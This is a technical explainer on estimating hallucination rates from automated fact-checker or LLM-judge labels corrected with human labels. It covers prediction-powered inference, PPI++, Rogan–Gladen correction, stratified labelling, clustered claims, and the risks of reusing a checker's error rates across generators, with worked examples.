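A correction with known M and F goes wrong when a team measures those rates on one generator's text and applies them to another's. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by using human labels for a sample of the text whose error rate the team wants to know. It doesn't require estimates of M or F, and it also works with a checker that returns only a label.

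### The estimate step by step

Suppose a generator has written 10,000 claims. A team runs the checker on all of them, and it flags 8.75%. The team then draws 300 of the 10,000 claims at random and has people label them.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say unsupported | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| People say supported | 15 | 270 | 285 |
| Total | 27 | 273 | 300 |

In this sample, people reject 5% of the claims and the checker flags 9%. The human rate is 4 points lower, so PPI takes 4 points off the checker's rate for the whole text:

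8.75% + (5% − 9%) = 4.75%

Only disagreements between the checker and the human labels affect the correction. The checker missed 3 errors and raised 15 false alarms, so it overcounted errors by 12 in 300 claims, or 4 percentage points.

PPI is unbiased whatever M and F are. Over many random samples, the checker's rate on the whole text averages r and the human-minus-checker gap averages e − r, so their sum averages e. A bad checker makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is unbiased for samples of any size. The Rogan–Gladen correction is biased when the labelled set is small, because it divides by an estimated J.

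The proof requires a random sample. Suppose the team instead labels 150 flagged claims and 150 passed ones, and that M = 20%, F = 5% and e = 5%. About 46% of the flagged claims and 1% of the passed ones are then wrong, so people mark about 23% of the sample as wrong, while the checker flags 50%. If the team doesn't adjust for how it selected the claims, the formula gives an error rate of −18%.

Adjusting the checker to fit the labelled claims also invalidates the correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, includes even informal adjustments, such as rewording an LLM judge's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with people. The checker then agrees with people more closely on the sample than on the rest of the text, so the measured gap between its labels and theirs is too small. Teams therefore need a separate set of labelled claims for developing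 the checker.

### Giving the checker less weight

The same calculation can start from the human rate:

5% + (8.75% − 9%) = 4.75%

In this form, the checker is used to test whether the sample is typical. It flags 9% of claims in the sample and 8.75% in the whole text, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate too. PPI lowers the human rate by the full difference of 0.25 percentage points, which is too much because more than half of the flagged claims are correct.

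A later version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate in sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the checker, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. From Chen and colleagues' results, the weight that makes it most precise is

λ = J × e(1 − e)/(r(1 − r))

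The weight equals the share of flagged claims that are wrong minus the share of passed claims that are wrong. In the sample, those shares are 12/27 (44.4%) and 3/273 (1.1%), so the weight is 0.43 and the tuned estimate is 4.89%.

A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. If 44.4% of flagged claims and 1.1% of passed claims are wrong throughout the text, the 875 flagged claims contain about 389 errors and the 9,125 passed claims about 100, for a total of 489 errors in 10,000 claims, or 4.89%. Calculated this way, the estimate can't fall below zero.

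Chen and colleagues use this idea to describe each method as substituting a number for the missing human label. Plain PPI substitutes 1 for a flagged claim and 0 for a passed one. The best substitutes are the actual shares of wrong claims in the two groups. An estimator that uses those shares is "efficient", meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance. Chen and colleagues prove that tuned PPI matches this estimator when both people and the checker give yes-or-no labels.

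The table shows each method applied to the 300 labels above, with the margins expected when M = 20%, F = 5% and e = 5%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected count | 8.75% | ±0.6 |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | ±2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.7% | ±3.6 |
| Plain PPI | 4.75% | ±2.7 |
| Tuned PPI | 4.9% | ±2.0 |

Only the uncorrected count's interval excludes the true rate. Plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen are both less precise than using the human labels alone. When unlabelled text is plentiful, plain PPI is more precise than human labels alone only if the best weight for the checker's labels is above one half, and here it is about 0.45.

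Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the checker is perfect. The proof assumes that J is above zero and that the labelled claims are a random sample of the text. Rogan–Gladen, however, can use labels from text with a different error rate, as long as M and F are the same in both texts.

In their simulations, each run had 2,000 items, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200, and the judge was right 60% to 80% of the time on each class. Tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on both classes, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's. The best current factuality checkers are more accurate than these judges, so Rogan–Gladen's disadvantage would be smaller with them.

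### What a checker is worth in human labels

If people label m random claims and nobody uses a checker, the variance of the estimated error rate is e(1 − e)/m. To find out how much a checker reduces it, suppose there is so much unlabelled text that the checker's overall rate has no sampling error. The variance of the weighted estimate is then

[e(1 − e) − 2λC + λ²r(1 − r)]/m

C is the covariance between the human and the checker's labels. Caught errors make up e(1 − M) of all claims, and chance alone would produce e × r, so C = e(1 − M) − e × r, which simplifies to J × e(1 − e). Inserting the best weight, C/(r(1 − r)), gives

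(1 − ρ²) × e(1 − e)/m, where ρ² = J² × e(1 − e)/(r(1 − r))

ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. Each human label therefore does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. With e = 5%, M = 20% and F = 5%, ρ² is 0.33, and 100 labels do the work of about 150.

The gain is smaller when there are few unlabelled claims. Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)), where N is the total number of claims. With this checker, labelling 300 of 10,000 claims gives an effective number of 444, but labelling 300 of 600 gives only 360.

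Measuring a 5% error rate to within one point takes roughly 1,800 human labels without a checker and 1,200 with this one. The 600 labels saved would cost around $80 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid. The checker saves more money when the annotators are doctors or lawyers.

The next table applies the formula to checkers from earlier sections, assuming unlimited unlabelled text. The last two columns assume that M and F stay the same at a lower error rate.

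| Checker and test set | True rate there | 100 labels count as | If the true rate is 5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, TruthfulQA | 47.1% | 577 | 153 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 told to flag false details, short answers | 44.6% | 227 | 127 | 106 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MediaSum | 19.5% | 128 | 114 | 104 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MediaSum | 19.5% | 128 | 111 | 102 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa, MediaSum | 19.5% | 111 | 104 | 101 |

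On MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo's raw count is much further off than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's, but the two checkers are equally useful for PPI. PPI removes the bias from both counts, so a checker's usefulness depends on how closely its labels track the human ones.

A checker's value falls steeply as generators improve, because most of its flags are then false alarms and do little to locate the errors. A team measuring a very accurate generator therefore saves almost no human labelling by using any of these checkers.

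### When human labels alone do better

Since every correction needs human labels, a team could simply report the error rate that people found. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than that. With many labels and unlimited unlabelled text, the condition is

[(1 − e)F(1 − F) + eM(1 − M)]/J² < e(1 − e)

If M and F are equal, both must be below about 15% when half of the claims are wrong, about 4% when 5% are wrong, and about 1% when 1% are wrong.

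Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Chatbot Arena votes. None met the condition, though Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. Factuality judges can do better, because it is easier to agree on whether a document supports a claim than on which of two answers a person will prefer. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 mini easily meets the condition at the test set's error rate of 47%, but with the same M and F it would fail at an error rate of 5%.

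Tuned PPI doesn't need to meet this condition. If the checker is useless, the best weight for its verdicts is zero and the estimate is the rate in the human labels, so in large samples tuned PPI is never less precise than the labels alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds that tuned PPI's performance degrades more slowly than Rogan–Gladen's as J falls.

With few labels, the weight is uncertain and the advantage can disappear. Arawjo simulated statistical tests that compare groups and found that using a judge became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where it made the labels as informative as roughly 1.5 times as many labels alone. Below 0.2, a judge was not worth using. By this rule, none of the five checkers in the table above would clearly be worth using at an error rate of 5%, and three would not be worth using at all.

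In Chen and colleagues' own test on Chatbot Arena, adding a weak judge's verdicts to the human labels didn't narrow the interval for the win rate. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, used 10% of the votes as labels, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For the 41 to 49 human labels alone, the standard formula for a proportion gives a width of about 23 to 26 points.

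Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system tested, with 15 as an absolute minimum. This is far too few for hallucination rates, because if 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no errors.

A small sample can also make the checker look perfect. When e is 5%, a checker with M = 20% and F = 5% has about a 17% chance of agreeing with people on all 30 randomly chosen claims. Plain PPI then makes no allowance for checker errors, so it returns the raw count of 8.75% with a margin of only ±0.6 points. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary claims to the sample in such cases, one miss and one false alarm. The estimate stays at 8.75%, but the margin grows to almost nine points, which better reflects the uncertainty of a 30-label sample.

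### The "twice the data" limit

A better correction formula wouldn't raise these gains much. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that with yes-or-no labels and random sampling, no unbiased method has a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI. The correlation between the checker's labels and human labels therefore limits how much human labelling the checker can save, however much text it labels.

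Their main result is that this ceiling is a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For factuality checking, this applies when the checker mislabels at least as large a share of claims as the generator gets wrong, but is still right at least half of the time. ρ² then can't exceed 0.5, so combining 100 labels with the checker's verdicts can't give a more precise estimate than 200 labels alone.

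For a generator with an error rate of 5%, the limit of 2 applies unless the checker labels more than 95% of the claims correctly. The checker with M = 20% and F = 5% mislabels 5.75% of them, so the limit applies, and its gain is 1.5. The limit does not apply to GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA, where it mislabelled 4.7% of answers while the generators got 47% wrong. If a checker makes a quarter as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from 2 to 8.

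Dorner and colleagues had in mind tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. That assumption fits factuality less well, because checking a claim against a supplied document can be much easier than writing from memory. But the limit is still hard to avoid when the generator is very accurate. At an error rate of 1%, avoiding it takes a checker that agrees with the reference labels on more than 99% of claims, and even the individual *MiniCheck* annotators agreed with their group's consensus much less often than that.

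A checker that often agrees with people may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. When 5% of claims are wrong, a checker that flags 5% at random agrees with people on 90.5% of them, but its labels give no information about which claims are wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased judge can be this uninformative at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Trained fact-checkers also return scores, which a team can use in prediction-powered inference (PPI) without choosing a threshold. Chen and colleagues found that when the relationship between scores and human judgments is curved, fitting that curve on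 the labelled sample gives narrower confidence intervals than using a single weight.

### Labelling more of the flagged claims

The factor of two applies when every claim has the same chance of being labelled. A team can do better by labelling flagged claims at a higher rate than the rest, if it weights the results to correct for the imbalance.

In the running example, 46% of flagged claims are wrong but only 1% of passed ones are. People's verdicts are much harder to predict for flagged claims, so an extra label there is more informative. The standard formula for allocating a sample between groups splits 300 labels into about 94 flagged claims and 206 passed ones. The team then multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the text (8.75% for flagged claims and 91.25% for passed ones) and adds the results. This lowers the margin from ±2.0 points to ±1.6, a precision that would take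 more than 700 random labels without a checker.

The estimate is weakest for the passed group, where the 206 labels would turn up only two or three errors on average. Each of these represents about 44 errors in the full text, so finding one more or one fewer moves the estimate by 0.44 points. With so few errors, the usual symmetric margin describes the uncertainty poorly.

In 2024, Adam Fisch and colleagues proposed stratified PPI, which applies a similar idea to groups of any kind by estimating the correction within each group. Dorner and colleagues tested it on strong models and found that it rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

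*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* instead builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. It too has a stratified version, for judges whose error rates vary between kinds of output, so it may suit checkers whose F differs between, say, copied and paraphrased text.

### Claims from the same response

These margins assume that the labelled claims are independent. Claims from the same response often aren't, because the generator's errors and the checker's errors can both cluster within a response. This can make the interval much too narrow, though it doesn't bias the estimate if the sample is random.

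Suppose each response has 30 claims, and the team labels every claim in ten random responses to get its 300 labels. If the correlation within responses is only 0.1, the variance is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times the value given by the formula. The 300 labels are then equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the margin for tuned PPI is about ±4 points instead of ±2. The relevant correlation is between the differences left after subtracting the weighted checker's label from the human label, so a checker that catches whole clusters of errors reduces this loss of precision.

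Drawing 300 single claims from many different responses mostly avoids the problem, but annotators must read a new document or run a new search for almost every claim. Labelling whole responses takes less work per claim. The team can then get a suitable interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing responses with replacement, recalculating the estimate each time and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises resampling the unit that matches the evaluation's design, which here is the response rather than the claim. Ten responses would be too few, since Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals are too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

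For a response-level error rate, each labelled response is one observation. An annotator can stop checking a response at the first error but has to check all 30 claims if there are none, so labelling 300 responses from an accurate generator would require close to 9,000 claim checks.

### Tests on retrieved documents and paired systems

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), a tool for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, was an early use of PPI to estimate hallucination rates. ARES trains small judges on synthetic questions with good and bad answers, all written by a language model. One judge labels each answer as faithful or unfaithful to the retrieved passage. PPI then combines these labels with a human-labelled set of about 150 or more examples to give a 95% interval for the rate.

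ARES estimated the hallucination rate to within 2.5 percentage points on a dataset of answers with human attribution labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report needing 78% fewer annotations than their annotation-based baseline. An error of 2.5 points is small for a system that hallucinates in 20% of its answers, but too large to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

ARES doesn't fully meet the conditions for an unbiased estimate, because it uses the same human-labelled set to decide when to stop training the judges and to measure their errors. The judges may therefore look slightly better on those examples than on new ones. The effect is probably small, since the labels influence only when training stops, but using a separate set for each step would avoid it.

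Later applications have reduced labelling modestly. In the work that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, PPI rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it. An equivalent method from 2018 saved only about 10% of the labelling when used with the word-overlap measures and other automatic metrics of the time.

PPI can be more valuable for removing a bias than for saving labels. Arawjo simulated scores for two versions of a feedback tool, one of which wrote shorter text. The judge favoured long answers, and its raw scores for 60 sessions showed no clear difference between the versions (−0.08 points out of 25, interval −1.15 to 0.98). After PPI correction with 15 human-labelled sessions, scored for both versions, the version with shorter text scored 1.43 points higher (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's scores agreed closely with the human scores (coefficient 0.83),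 so an agreement check alone would not have revealed the bias.

The same risk exists for yes-or-no labels. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally called almost perfect agreement. Tests using its labels still found a statistically significant difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, when a correct test would do so 5% of the time. Tests corrected with PPI stayed close to 5% when humans labelled random samples of both systems' outputs.

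## Whether a correction carries over to another system

PPI needs new human labels for every generator. A team that has already measured a checker's M and F on one generator would rather reuse them for the next. Reusing them works if M and F are the same for both generators and only the true error rate e differs. If M or F differs too, the corrected comparison can be less accurate than the uncorrected one.

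### When only the error rate changes

Lee and colleagues set out five ways of estimating a rate and the assumption behind each. They then simulated a judge with M = 30% and F = 10% in both the new text and the calibration set. The new text had 1,000 items and an error rate of 50%, which is the rate the estimates should match. The calibration set had 200 items, and its error rate ranged from 25% to 75%. The last two columns of the table give the estimates that these settings imply at those two extremes, ignoring sampling noise.

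| Method | What it assumes | Calibration error rate 25% | Calibration error rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | The judge's mistakes cancel out in the new text | 40% | 40% |
| Human rate in the calibration set | Both texts have the same true error rate | 25% | 75% |
| Plain PPI | The gap between the human and the judge's rate is the same | 40% | 60% |
| Conditional calibration | The same shares of flagged and of passed items are wrong | 34% | 68% |
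| Rogan–Gladen | M and F are the same | 50% | 50% |

Averaged over 10,000 runs, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across the whole range of error rates. PPI can be biased because it applies the judge's bias on the human-labeled text to the new text, and that bias changes with the error rate. When the labeled text has a 25% error rate, the judge's false alarms and misses cancel out, so PPI makes no correction and the new text's count stays 10 points too low. When the labeled text has a 75% error rate, the judge undercounts by 20 points, so PPI adds 20 points to the new text's count and makes it 10 points too high.

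Conditional calibration drifts from the true error rate when it is applied to a system with a different one, because the share of flagged items that are wrong and the share of passed items that are wrong both rise with the error rate. Tuned PPI relies on the same shares, so although tuning makes PPI more precise on text from the system it was tuned on, it also makes the estimate drift further on text from other systems.

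These results don't count against PPI as the previous section described it, because labels drawn at random from the text itself involve no shift.

### When the checker's mistakes change too

Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates by noting that the same judge and prompt are commonly used on both sets. They also concede that length, style or the type of prompt may affect the judge differently in each set. This is clear in the MARCO answers, where correcting Llama-2-70B's count with an F measured on GPT-4's answers would give a rate of at least 17.8%, although people rejected 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's claims.

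In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler works out the bias from reusing one model's M and F for another. In the notation used here it is

bias = [(1 − e)ΔF − eΔM] / J

where e is the new generator's true error rate, ΔF and ΔM are its false-alarm and miss rates minus those of the old generator, and J belongs to the old one. If ΔF and ΔM are both zero, the bias is zero whatever e is, which is Lee and colleagues' result. The two papers therefore agree. Lee and colleagues varied the error rate and held the judge's mistakes fixed, while Fiedler let the mistakes vary.

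At an error rate of 5%, a change in F shifts the raw count 19 times as much as the same change in M. Suppose two generators both have that error rate and the checker misses 20% of the errors in each, but F is 5% for the old generator and 8% for the new one. The raw counts are 8.75% and 11.6%. Correcting both with the old generator's M and F gives 5% and 8.8%. The correction brings both estimates closer to the true 5%, but it widens the false difference between the generators from 2.85 points to 3.8.

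The shared correction divides the raw gap by J. This restores a real difference that the checker shrank, but it also enlarges a false difference caused by the checker's mistakes.

The checker's reported rate would rise from 8.75% to 11.6% if F alone rose to 8%, but also if M and F stayed the same and the new generator's error rate were 8.8%. Only labels on the new generator's text can show which happened.

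### Why PPI doesn't get around the problem

A team might hope to keep PPI's stability and still reuse old labels. Fiedler shows that this leads back to Rogan–Gladen. Suppose people have labelled generator C's claims, with a human rate of e_C and a checker rate of r_C, and the team has only the checker's rate r_A for generator A. The PPI estimate for A is

e_C + λ(r_A − r_C)

If M and F are the same for both generators, r_A − r_C equals J(e_A − e_C), because F cancels. The estimate can then equal e_A only if λ = 1/J. In the labelled sample r_C = F + J × e_C, so e_C = (r_C − F)/J. Substituting both gives

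(r_C − F)/J + (r_A − r_C)/J = (r_A − F)/J

which is the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

If a checker has M = 20% and F = 5%, then J = 0.75. It reports 8.75% for system C, whose true rate is 5%, and 12.5% for system A, whose true rate is 10%. To estimate A's rate from C's labels, the 3.75-point gap between the reported rates is multiplied by a weight and added to C's true rate. A weight of 1/J gives 5% + 3.75%/0.75 = 10%, which is correct. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1 and gives 8.75%, and the weight that was best for C's own text, about 0.45, gives 6.7%. PPI gives a worse checker less weight when the labels come from the text being measured, but reused labels require more weight, because every method that recovers the true gap from the checker's gap has to divide by J, which is smaller for a worse checker.

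### A false winner on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The study measures whether answers are correct, not whether a document supports a claim. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels.

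Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only Qwen 2.5's labels, as if Qwen 2.5 were the existing model and Gemma 3 were a possible replacement with no labelling budget. The table gives Qwen 2.5's error rate minus Gemma 3's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means that Gemma 3 made fewer errors.

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
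|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

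In biology, the shared correction led to a confident choice of the wrong model. Mistral Large had flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's, so the raw comparison already wrongly favoured Qwen 2.5. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38 widened it to −33. In maths, the two models were practically tied, and the shared correction roughly doubled a false lead for Qwen 2.5 with one judge and increased it by half with the other.

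Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but in biology the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right there but overestimated it by about 10 points. An unlucky split looks like a better explanation for this than the poor judges Fiedler links it to, because a poor judge can't bias PPI by itself. When J is this low, PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight and mostly returns the error rate in the labelled third. Gemma 3's error rate was about 19% in that third and 23.4% on the other questions.

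A checker can compare two models accurately even when it miscounts the errors of both. In law, Mistral Large put both models' error rates at about 29%, when the true rates were 67% and 69%. The two biases were almost equal, so the raw difference between the models was within 0.1 points of the true difference.

### Agents that do tasks

The largest test on real outputs is Li's (2026) *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, which covers coding agents, whose software fixes either pass or fail a project's tests. Three judges read the fixes from 20 pairs of successive agent versions, giving 60 comparisons. Correcting the new version's rate with the old version's M and F raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, and was worse than no correction in 59 of the 60 cases.

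These judges were weak, with median J values between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction magnified noise as well as real changes. When Li simulated judges whose mistakes didn't depend on the agent, the correction still made the error about 1.7 times as large. The observed increase was fivefold, so most of it reflects mistakes that did depend on the agent.

All three judges passed failed fixes more often when a stronger agent had written them, even on the same task, so M rose with the agent's ability. If factuality checkers do the same, they exaggerate the progress of strong generators. However, when the error rate is a few per cent, a change in M changes the count very little.

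A mismatch in standards can have the same effect. In one of Li's tests on customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the benchmark's own score put GPT-4o 9.0 points below. In many of its rejections, the judge cited a rule against calling a tool and replying in the same turn, which the benchmark didn't score. Claude broke this rule constantly, and GPT-4o much less often. The judge's error rates on GPT-4o's conversations therefore couldn't have corrected for how often Claude broke it.

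Lee and colleagues suggest estimating M and F separately for groups such as short and long responses, then correcting each group on its own. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found in simulation that this takes many labels. They divided agents' work into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the groups that had at least five labels of each class covered only 21% of the new agent's work. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but the estimates were still off by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's work reduced the average error to about two points.

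*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) models how judges differ from human preferences depending on features such as length and formatting, and uses this to rank a model that has no human comparisons. The method can only remove biases that its features capture.

### Checking whether M and F are stable

Fiedler proposes calculating J for each model and the difference in J between the models, both with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. If J is low, the corrected rates will be unstable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the same correction cannot be used for both models. Both problems were clear in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

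The shared correction failed on the maths results even though they passed the second check. The interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero. But its false-alarm rate was 11.3% on Gemma 3's answers and 5.3% on Qwen 2.5's, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. By Fiedler's formula, the measured differences in M and F bias Gemma 3's corrected error rate upwards by about 5.4 points.

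J can stay the same when M and F change, because it depends only on their sum. If F rises by five points and M falls by five, J is unchanged, but the corrected rate is off by 5/J points, or 6.7 points when J is 0.75. For generators with few errors, the difference in F is the better warning sign, so a report should give M and F separately.

Either check requires labeling claims from the new generator, which sharing a correction was meant to avoid. If F is about 5%, a team that wants to estimate the difference between two generators' F to within two percentage points would need to label about 900 supported claims from each. With that many labels, it could estimate the new generator's error rate directly.

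Calibrating each model separately doesn't have to take more labels in total. For the PPI++ results in the table, Fiedler used as many labels as for the shared correction, but took half from each model. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals by about 40%. But with 1,200 labelled claims per generator, enough to measure a 5% rate to within about one percentage point, a leaderboard of 20 generators would need 24,000 labels, instead of 1,200 for a shared correction. At the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for a biography of about 30 claims, 24,000 labels would cost about $3,200.

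### Comparing two generators

The procedure below adapts Li's paired audit to hallucination rates. The team first holds constant everything that can change the count: the definition of an error, the method of splitting text into claims, the evidence source, the treatment of refusals, and the checker's version and prompt. According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), results need re-anchoring with human labels if the judge's version, prompt or criteria change between comparisons.

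Both generators then answer the same prompts, and the checker labels all of their claims. The team picks some of the prompts at random, and people label claims from both generators' responses without seeing the checker's verdict or the generator's name. Labelling one random claim per response avoids clusters of related errors. If the reported rate is a share of all claims, the team has to give claims from longer responses more weight.

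The estimate works as PPI++ does for a single rate, but with differences:

human difference in sample + λ × (checker's difference on all prompts − checker's difference in sample)

Suppose the checker flags 8.75% of the old generator's claims and 11.6% of the new one's on 5,000 prompts, a difference of 2.85 points. On 1,000 sampled prompts, people reject 4.9% and 5.2% of the claims, a difference of 0.3 points, while the checker flags 8.9% and 12.0%, a difference of 3.1 points. With a weight of 0.4 on the checker's differences, the corrected difference is 0.3 + 0.4 × (2.85 − 3.1) = 0.2 points, with a margin of about ±1.7 points if the two generators' errors are independent. The apparent increase in hallucinations came from the checker. When people label several claims per response, a suitable interval can be found by bootstrapping whole prompts and keeping both generators' responses to each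 prompt together.

The number of prompts to label depends on d, the share of prompts on which people's verdicts on the two generators differ. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D at the usual 5% level, Li's formula gives

n = 7.85 × (d − D²)(1 − ρ²)/D²

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the checker's differences. To tell a 5% error rate from a 3% one when d is 7%, a team needs about 1,370 prompts without a checker. With ρ = 0.46, the median in one of Li's datasets, it needs about 1,080. The saving is usually smaller than for a single rate. On the coding agents, PPI++ narrowed the interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks. Li treats 40 tasks as a rough minimum for a trustworthy interval, but with errors this rare 40 prompts would be far too few.

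The team should choose the sample size n before it starts. If it checks the interval after every label and stops when the result looks decisive, the interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues that recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 items, every interval contained the true rate in only about 54% of runs.

A report of the comparison should give the raw rates, the human rates in the sample, and the corrected difference with its interval. It should also state how many prompts and how many erroneous claims people labelled, and give M and F for each generator so that readers can see whether the checker performed similarly on both generators.

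If the interval includes zero, the team can say only that it found no clear difference, even if the raw counts are far apart. The claim should also be weaker if the sample contains only a few errors, or if the result changes sign when the team leaves the checker out. For a leaderboard, Ameur and colleagues recommend giving each system a range of ranks, such as second to fifth, that reflects only the differences the data support.

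A team with no labels for the new generator can still publish a range. When the checker reports 11.6% and M is 20%, the true rate is 12.3% if F is 2% and 5.0% if F is 8%. If the old generator's rate is 5%, the new generator's rate could be the same or more than twice as high. The range does not establish which generator hallucinates less, so the team has reason to label some of the new generator's claims.
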